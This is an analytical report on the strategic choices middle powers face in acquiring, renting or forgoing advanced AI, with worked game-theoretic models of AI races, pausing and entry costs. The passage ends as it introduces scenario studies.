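# Strategic incentives for states and smaller actors to acquire or forgo advanced AI capabilities

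## What can be acquired, and what the alternatives are

Governments outside the United States and China have to decide how to obtain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how much of it they need to own. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models, and most of the world's AI computing power is in those two countries. Other governments can fund their own model, pay to use a foreign one, specialize in a part of the industry where their firms already lead, or stay out. Armed groups and small firms have fewer options. They can buy or download AI, but they rarely have the money to build it and are not invited to sign treaties about it.

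Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so the set changes every few months. Lawyers prefer a fixed threshold, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the one in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, neither the French company Mistral AI nor the Canadian company Cohere has reached that threshold. Weapons-relevant AI is a separate but overlapping category that covers any AI that adds to military or cyber power, from drone guidance software to general models that can find flaws in other people's software.

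Scholars of international relations have never agreed on whether to define a middle power by its military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or description of itself. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but has enough market, regional or regulatory influence to affect how others use it. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which one based on wealth would exclude. In discussions of security, the term fits any state with substantial economic or military power but no leading frontier developer, which in practice means most advanced economies other than the United States and China. An older essay, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers*, gave Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea as examples and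 observed that such countries usually have more capital than labour. That is one reason for them to want machines that reduce their need for workers and soldiers.

Sovereign AI is AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's permission. Hardly any state could meet that standard at every layer of the supply chain. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 positions, and distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it operates. Swiss companies occupy nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while activities in Vietnam account for four. Hosting a firm's headquarters or its operations does not by itself give a government control. Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) concludes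 from India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, so it makes more sense to assess sovereignty one layer at a time. Japan's Noetra project, which has drawn investment from 44 companies and organisations, will develop Japanese models for robots and factories. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it plans to train them on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia, which leaves its hardware exposed to American law.

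### Three different purchases

Narrow military AI does one job, such as steering a drone onto a target, picking out vehicles in aerial pictures, or ranking possible targets for an officer to consider. Some of these programs are small enough to run on a chip inside the weapon, so a state can acquire them by buying the weapon. The purchase does not include everything the weapon needs, however. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recounts how Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in 2022 lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service in the area. The drones failed because they lost a communications link, not because of any AI, but AI-guided weapons often depend on the same satellites, as well as on foreign chips and cloud services.

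Access to a general frontier model is a service. The user sends requests over a network to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A ministry can have the best available performance within days and pay nothing towards training. In return the developer can refuse a request or end the service, and whichever government has legal authority over the developer can order it to do so. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) locates the real chokepoint of frontier AI in this legal authority. (A chokepoint is a supply-chain input that few can provide and that others cannot quickly replace.)

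The ability to build frontier models has to be maintained. It requires chips, electricity, data, engineers who have done the work before, and the money to replace each model as it becomes outdated. A state with this ability can decide what its model will and will not do, and can keep the results secret.

Different AI capabilities serve different purposes. Building a national chatbot does not improve missile guidance, for example, and a good drone seeker is no use for detecting flaws in a bank's network. Public debate often groups them together as "AI capability", so money can be spent on the wrong one.

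### Six options

**Build.** South Korea is running a state-backed contest for a domestic general-purpose model. In August 2026 its science ministry cut the field to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) makes the most forceful argument for building a frontier system, though Leicht mostly recommends against it. The argument assumes that the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on Washington to share them. If both premises hold, a state without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, and building one is worth almost any price. Leicht places the disagreement in the premises, since models slightly behind the best may be good enough, Washington may be a tolerable partner, or another technical approach may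 let latecomers catch up. States could also build jointly. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the European Union and like-minded states pool the cost, because catching up is probably too expensive for any one of them.

**Buying access.** In 2026 the American developer Anthropic offered Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, though it later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how much the rest of the world depends on American decisions.

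One option is to **run open-weight models**, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Singapore's national AI programme built a Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. No one can recall a copy that a state has already downloaded, but later versions may not be open. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Open-weight models are a weaker option when what Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium is large, meaning that the best systems have a big practical advantage over open or cheap alternatives. Brookings judges that near-frontier Chinese models, available at very low marginal cost, already weaken the commercial case for building another general model at home.

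One alternative is to ally with a leading AI power, as the UAE did when it became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes Abu Dhabi as aligning from a position of strength, trading capital, energy and location for access to advanced models. It also warns that an aligned state is betting that one superpower will keep providing what it needs. Such a state may also have to give up other partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping with 24 signatories, and Brookings describes a draft letter in which the State Department tells recipients that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft is undated, and the State Department may never have sent it.

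**A state can hold a chokepoint.** The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Such a position is hard to create deliberately because a government would have to guess which component will matter in ten years. It is also easy to lose. Chatham House cites the 2014 sale of the British laboratory DeepMind to Google, for a little over $500 million, as a strategic loss that seemed at the time to be a vote of confidence. The host government also doesn't always have sole control over exports, because American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms produce with American technology.

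**A state can abstain and press others to abstain.** Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and four other states proposed in November 2026 to open negotiations on rules for weapons that kill without human control. The conference agreed instead to two more years of discussion, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A state may also do one without the other. It may campaign for a treaty but keep its own programme going until rivals sign, or it may quietly abstain without asking others to do so.

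Most governments combine several of these. Japan rents American computing power and frontier models, pays for Japanese-language models for its civil service, and also has Noetra. Chatham House calls this "hedging" and thinks it suits states with deep technical expertise and no pressing threat to their existence. Hedging costs more than running a single supplier's system, and in defence it can make every supplier suspicious.

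### What a capability is supposed to achieve

Claims that AI brings "power" or "leverage" usually conflate three benefits. Deterrence prevents an action by threatening to punish whoever takes it. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, uses a threat to make another party give something up or change what it is doing. Bargaining power over trade or access is the ability to get better terms from a supplier or partner, and need not involve force.

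Suppose a small coastal state lies across a strait from a stronger neighbour. It buys five thousand cheap drones whose software can steer them into a ship even after jamming has cut the link to the operator. The drones may deter the neighbour from invading, because its admirals now expect to lose many landing craft. But if the neighbour seized an island from the small state twenty years ago, the drones will probably not get it back. The small state would have to threaten to start a war that it would lose, and the neighbour would have to retreat in public, so the neighbour has good reason to ignore the threat. The drones also would not help persuade a foreign chip-maker to deliver sooner or a foreign AI company to keep the state's account open.

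By contrast, the Netherlands' monopoly in lithography machines gives it a voice whenever others negotiate over chips, but would not stop an invasion.

States can also gain bargaining power from the option to switch suppliers. The Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a bloc of middle powers could win better terms from Washington by credibly threatening to move to open-weight models. The threat is strongest when open models can do nearly everything the best closed ones can, because switching to much weaker models would mainly hurt the middle powers themselves. States may also have to bargain with AI companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* points out that these companies could themselves cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content rules.

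General AI models that can find software flaws are hard to use for deterrence. To threaten a rival with a cyberattack, a state has to convince the rival that it can carry one out, but the most convincing demonstration reveals the flaw and lets the rival repair it. These models are more clearly useful for finding and repairing flaws in the state's own software, which protects the state whether or not its rivals know about it.

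Acquisition also changes what others do. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive arming makes others less secure and leads them to arm, so all of them may spend more and end up no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when observers cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Much weapons-relevant AI is hard to tell apart in this way. A coastal minefield is plainly defensive, but a model that finds software flaws serves attack and defence equally well, and a neighbour watching a new data centre go up cannot see which use its owner intends. The coastal state's drones fall somewhere between, depending on their range.

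Some states want AI for the standing it confers. The Atlantic Council rejects a common picture of Gulf states as wealthy customers who import frontier AI as a "credential of modernity". In practice, prestige and security are hard to separate. When South Korea announced the results of its model contest, the vice-minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, cited other countries' export controls, national security and economic sovereignty, and then called the effort a challenge for the whole nation to stand at the front of the world's AI industry (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). If governments acquire AI partly for show, the fact that many of them are acquiring it is little evidence that it makes them safer.

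### Who holds the frontier at the end of 2026

In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two. Kimi is also the best open-weight model, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best closed models on a separate index. Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, China about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself, and everyone else some 18 percent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre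 at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, just as a new American rule began to require licences for the chips used to provide it. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

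The 18 percent figure overstates how much computing capacity middle powers control. Much of the capacity rented by Chinese tenants is in Johor, Malaysia, so it counts towards Malaysia's share by location even though the tenants are the ones using it.

### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

Before buying its drones, the coastal state would want to know whether its neighbour will respond by arming and leave both worse off. It can use a formal model, meaning a mathematical description of players, their choices and their payoffs, to work out the conditions under which this will happen, but not whether those conditions hold in its own strait, because the modeller assumes the payoffs.

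Nuclear history is the longest record of what governments actually do with a fearsome new weapon. It includes states that acquired the bomb, states that tried to coerce others with it and states that gave it up. But the cases are few, and AI systems differ from warheads in important ways, since they can fall three months behind the best one on the market and can be rented by the hour.

Recent wars show whether drones still hit their targets once the enemy starts jamming, hiding and building drones of its own. They are a poor guide to deterrence, because every war is a case in which deterrence failed or no one attempted it, and invasions that were called off leave little evidence. Cost accounts cover the price of acquiring a capability and the recurring cost of keeping it useful as rivals and technology advance. Treasuries need those figures, but an expensive system that prevents an invasion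 may be a better use of money than a cheap one that deters nobody.

Much of the disagreement over middle powers and AI comes from applying the answer to one of these questions to another. A cheap drone that sinks a warship is good evidence about cheap drones, but people also cite it in support of national frontier models. Those models cost vastly more and don't sink ships, so they would have to justify their cost in some other way.

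## Formal models of racing and abstaining

The solution to a formal model of an AI race is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Nearly all these models have two main players, usually the United States and China or two AI companies, and they can represent a middle power only as a player that starts far behind. The prize is generally artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most work of economic or military value, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would greatly exceed human performance in almost all intellectual work. The models can help assess when a state would benefit from joining the race for the most powerful general systems and what would happen to it if it stayed out, but they do not cover cheap drones or targeting software.

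### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to produce the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between teams, and at full enmity that value is also 0.

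A team that slightly lowers its safety level is slightly more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. With a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, two teams both take every precaution, and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent.

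In this case, knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. If the two teams each learn their own capability, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks. If each also learns the other's capability, the risk is 42 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. However, extra teams make the race safer when capability counts for much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, since only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, it can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

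Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, provided that their number does not itself change the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the dangerous period of rapid AI improvement lasts 18 months when three laboratories race, and would last 69 months if they followed a common rule on research effort.

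Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, but most national frontier projects are much weaker than this assumes, so a government that funds one is usually not adding a team in the model's sense. With full information, the leading team's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. A national project well behind both would therefore not change the danger or win the race.

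### A race in which states may pause

The teams in that model have to race, and can choose only how carefully. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states, a leader and a laggard, choose between racing to ASI and pausing. Five quantities determine what each will do:

- D is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, and is zero when they are level.
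- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing from a rival's safe victory, and at 0 it gains as much as the winner.
- C is the cost of losing control of ASI, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states bear it, and it can be greater than 1.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The paper describes it as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins, so it works more like luck.
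- s is the safety level, set at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ))

and the laggard with probability 1 − P. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. Each state's expected utility, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is

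EU = Pr(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own) × C] + Pr(lose) × [s_rival × (1 − W) − (1 − s_rival) × C]

The first bracket is the value of winning the race, adjusted for the chance that the state loses control of its own system. The second is the value of losing the race. The state receives a share of the benefits if the rival keeps control of its system, and suffers the full harm from a catastrophe if the rival loses control.

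Setting the utility of pausing equal to that of racing gives the cost of catastrophe at which a state changes its mind. It depends on what the rival is doing. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The state pauses if C is at least

- [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × Q − 1, when the rival is pausing
- [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × Q − 1, when the rival is racing

Q is 1 − P for the leader and P for the laggard, which makes four thresholds. These divide the possibilities into four "worlds", as Roussel and colleagues call them. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

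Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and D = 0.2. The leader then wins 88 percent of the time if both states pause, and the laggard 12 percent. If the laggard races against a pausing leader, its chance rises to 38 percent. While the leader pauses, the laggard's threshold is

(1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.881 − 1 = 3.56

so it will pause only if it thinks that losing control would be at least about three and a half times as bad as winning would be good. The same sum for the leader, with 0.119 in place of 0.881, gives −0.38. A cost cannot be negative, so the leader will pause at any value of C as long as the laggard does.

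If C is 2, the laggard races. The leader sees this but keeps pausing, because C is above its threshold of 1.35 against a racing rival. This is the situation in Subversion, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.7 percent (the laggard's 38 percent chance of winning times a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins).

The formulas give these thresholds for three sizes of gap, with the other values unchanged:

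| Gap D | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 |
| 0.2 | any C | C ≥ 1.35 | C ≥ 3.56 | C ≥ 16.38 |
| 0.5 | any C | any C | C ≥ 4.14 | C ≥ 18.60 |

Two equal states have a trust problem when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. When the gap between them is 0.2, the problem disappears, because there is no value of C at which both states' choices depend on what the other does. Whether the race happens then depends on the lagging state.

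The exact numbers are unreliable because they depend heavily on the assumptions. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the laggard's threshold at D = 0.2 falls from 3.56 to 1.57, so at C = 2 it would pause. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7), the threshold is 2.19. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, but the same surveys could also support an estimate of 5 percent, which puts the threshold at 5.9. In all these cases, the laggard still needs a bigger threat than the leader does before it will pause.

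No one can measure C either. Governments' estimates of it are what matter, and Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of state AI safety institutes that these estimates are rising. That is fair evidence of growing worry, but it doesn't establish whether any government rates the loss at two, four or ten times the prize.

### Adding a price of entry

In the table, the laggard's threshold is higher at a gap of 0.5 than at 0.2. This does not necessarily make the most distant states the hardest to restrain, because the threshold shows only whether racing beats pausing, not by how much. A state with almost no chance of winning does about equally well whether it races or pauses. It races in this model because the only downside is its share of the added risk.

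Roussel and colleagues do not include a cost of entry, so what follows is an extension of their model and not one of their results. Suppose that a state has to pay a fixed cost k before it can race, measured as a share of the prize. With W = 1 and the leader pausing, the laggard's gain from racing is

gain = Pr(win if racing) × [s − (1 − s) × C] − Pr(win if pausing)

and it enters only if the gain is larger than k. At C = 2 the bracket equals 0.55. For a laggard at D = 0.2 the gain is 0.378 × 0.55 − 0.119, or about 0.088 of the prize. At D = 0.5 it is 0.0293 × 0.55 − 0.0067, or about 0.009. An entry cost of 2 percent of the prize would therefore keep the distant state out and make no difference to the close one. The gain is greatest, at about 0.093, when the gap is near 0.16, so a cost above a tenth of the prize would deter every laggard.

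This is the best formal argument for a middle power to stay out, but it is weaker if the government thinks the prize is enormous. Because k is the cost of entry as a share of the prize, almost any budget will then seem small. If the government values ASI at $10 trillion, a $50 billion programme gives a k of 0.005, and the state should still enter at D = 0.5 but not at D = 0.6, where the gain has dropped below 0.004. The decision therefore depends heavily on how far behind the state is and what entry costs, and accounts of frontier spending are a better guide to these than a model.

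### What coming second is worth

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating. The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of being first.

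Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is more than the shared cost c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, caution becomes the best reply to caution, and the countries have a coordination problem. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is worth 2, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a coordination problem when c is 3.

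In the RAND model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even when c is very large. Once one country accelerates, the other incurs c anyway and can only improve its chances by accelerating too. In Roussel's model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a country that pauses and still wins removes the danger. Roussel's model therefore has a case in which both states pause without having to trust each other, while the RAND model does not.

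Arguments about racing usually pay too little attention to B, which Abraham and colleagues define as what a country gains by adopting AGI that another country has built. For a middle power, B is the value of buying access. If B in the example rises from 2 to 8 because the leader shares generously, the temptation to accelerate falls from 2 to 0.5. If the leader cuts off foreign access, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's Mythos, B falls and building AGI becomes more attractive. A leading state that wants fewer countries to race therefore has a reason to be a reliable supplier.

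The RAND model also has a version played over many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and if it does not, both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Caution is easier to sustain when its interim returns are higher than those from acceleration, but the advantage it needs grows as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in each round. In the earlier example, with B at 2 and a shared cost of 1, the temptation exceeds the cost by 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution needs to return only 0.11 more per round than breaking ranks would. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to return 1 more.

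These returns probably matter more to a middle power than to either country in the model. A state far behind the leaders hardly changes who reaches AGI first by accelerating, so the terms involving A and B barely affect its decision. Its choice depends mainly on whether a national AI model earns more each round than renting a foreign one.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about the benefits and risks. If their beliefs differ, the less worried country may be in a prisoner's dilemma while the more worried one faces a coordination problem. In that case, the less worried country accelerates, and the other's best response is to accelerate too. Shared concern would therefore encourage restraint more than much greater concern in only one country. According to the RAND paper, countries would also need ways to verify each other's conduct.

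### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A long-running dispute about AI races is over whether a state would rather race alone than see everyone hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back, because 10 is more than 2. Changing only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to 12, would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

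Those who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma think that winning is worth a great deal and that the winner will probably control what it has built. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good, and that this would make any arms control agreement unstable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by giving each country a utility equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety then always loses ground if the other does not. The result follows easily because the utility function has no term for a disaster that hits both countries.

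Katzke and Futerman reply using their opponents' assumptions. If ASI would give its owner complete military dominance, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to a state that lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could do away with democracy at home. So even the state that wins the race may not survive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar judgement with less extreme payoffs, giving a state 5 if neither side races and 3 if it races alone.

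*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely losing control must be for racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint. If neither side gains or loses anything when neither builds ASI, the probability must exceed the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the loss from disaster. For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Supporters of racing often assume it is well over half, which is true only if disaster is no worse than victory is good.

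Under the trust reading, a state may still choose to race. Katzke and Futerman describe an America that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as human extinction, it builds. With their main payoffs, however, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so a verification system could be far from perfect and still work. Those payoffs are illustrative, and raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 9 raises the threshold to 50 percent.

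Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone will not slow the race at all. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side assumes that its opponent will deploy. The loss from catastrophe therefore appears in a state's payoff whether it deploys or waits, and it cancels out when Tan compares the two, leaving only the fear of coming second. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues model the decision before the race has begun, when a state can still affect whether anyone accelerates. Another RAND author, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that a one-shot version of the game leads to mutual sabotage, and that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

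The size of the catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision only if the state's own restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. That premise is doubtful for the United States or China, since either might build the system that matters, but it is nearly true for a middle power. A middle power is unlikely to build the winning system, and holding back its own would not make the winner's any safer. The size of the catastrophe therefore gives it very little reason either to race or to abstain, and its decision depends on its slim chance of winning, the terms of access and the cost of entry.

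### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption by varying decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners helps a state little, so states take few risks. In most cases the danger grows with decisiveness.

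They also revise the earlier finding about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. The loss of precautions dominates only when races are highly decisive. In less decisive races, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. The safest case is one in which states do not know even their own capabilities, but governments cannot choose that.

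Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would accept that it was behind. The US Air Force could not check the claim and believed something similar, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, where a wide gap was public knowledge, states such as Argentina and Brazil did not think it worthwhile to race for nuclear weapons. The cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit the model, and each has other possible explanations.

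When a middle power is publicly and obviously behind the leaders, it is less likely to waste money on a race it would lose, and the leaders are less likely to cut corners because of competition from it. Exaggerating a national AI programme for prestige could undo both benefits.

Most of these models allow each player one decision, whereas real governments can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh study how this changes the outcome in two models of competing firms, which they think may also apply to the United States and China. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, because the one that stops first knows the other will then prefer to follow. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops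 and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it likely that the other is irrational and will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When the firms trust each other moderately, slightly better monitoring can make matters worse, since it encourages each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Even in the restrained equilibrium, the firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits. Secrecy does harm because the longer a firm can hide a new model inside the company, the larger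 the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

### States that cannot win

A state with no chance of building ASI first is still exposed to the risk from other states' projects. In the example with C = 2, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and there is a 5.7 percent chance of catastrophe. Because a catastrophe harms everyone, this third state expects to lose about 0.11 of the prize's value, or 0.30 if both of the others race. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise calculate the expected risk of a race to a neutral third party. They also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's project can cause a disaster too, so a third state has reason to worry about every serious project, not only the likely winner's.

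A state outside the race would not protect itself by entering. At a gap of 0.5, racing was worth 0.009 of the prize before any entry cost, while a one-in-ten chance of persuading the laggard to pause would be worth 0.011. On these numbers diplomacy is worth slightly more, but only if one chance in ten is realistic. Advocates of acquiring advanced AI reply that states without serious AI programmes will have no influence over those that have them. These models cannot settle whether that is true, because in all of them a state's capability has no effect on whether others listen to it.

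Staying out is not safe either. With W = 1, the third state gets nothing even when someone else wins and keeps control. In the models, abstaining is its best choice because it would lose anyway, which is little reassurance to a government worried about domination.

The word "pause" is a more serious problem, because when both states pause in Roussel's model, one of them still wins, and does so safely. This is closer to slow and careful development than to a moratorium. If the laggard at D = 0.2 gave up ASI while the leader carried on carefully, the laggard would lose its 12 percent chance of winning, and its gain from racing instead would rise from 0.088 to 0.21. For the state at D = 0.5, the gain would rise only from 0.009 to 0.016.

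A genuine halt by the leader changes distant states' incentives far more. With nobody else in the race, even a weak state would eventually win, and at C = 2 its victory would be worth 0.55 of the prize. An entry cost of a few percent would no longer deter it, and it would abstain voluntarily only if C were above 5.7. This suggests that a moratorium between Washington and Beijing would make middle powers' abstention more valuable to both governments and give those powers something to bargain with.

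Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping to it. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader may therefore see little reason to share discoveries with such a state in return for restraint it would show anyway.

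Alliances, which none of these models includes, could move a state into that range. A merger of weak states can increase the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge because fewer teams usually means less danger. Suppose several middle powers at a gap of 0.5 pool their resources, as the European Council on Foreign Relations proposes, and halve the gap to 0.25. In the extended version of Roussel's model, their gain from racing against a pausing leader rises from 0.009 to 0.072 of the prize, so they could justify an entry cost eight times as high. The chance that their project ends in catastrophe also rises, from 0.4 percent to 4 percent.

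## Scenario studies of what a middle power can gain

Formal models leave out much of what a middle power has to bargain with, including its allies, its place in supply chains and its choice of supplier. Scenario studies include these factors. Researchers fix some assumptions about how AI will develop, reason out what each government would do, and ask which strategy would serve a given country best. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used a structured version of this method in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They consulted experts, identified the main uncertainties and used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the possible values of each uncertainty and look for mutually consistent combinations. Their five scenarios include a plateau in AI capabilities.

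A scenario study can show that a strategy suited to one future fails in another, but not how likely either future is. Missing steps are also harder to notice without equations, so the reader has to find the assumption that each recommendation depends on.

### Four worlds from two variables

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, think a middle power's choice should depend on how fast the best AI systems are improving and how large an advantage those systems have over open or cheap alternatives (the frontier premium). Each variable can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds: "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

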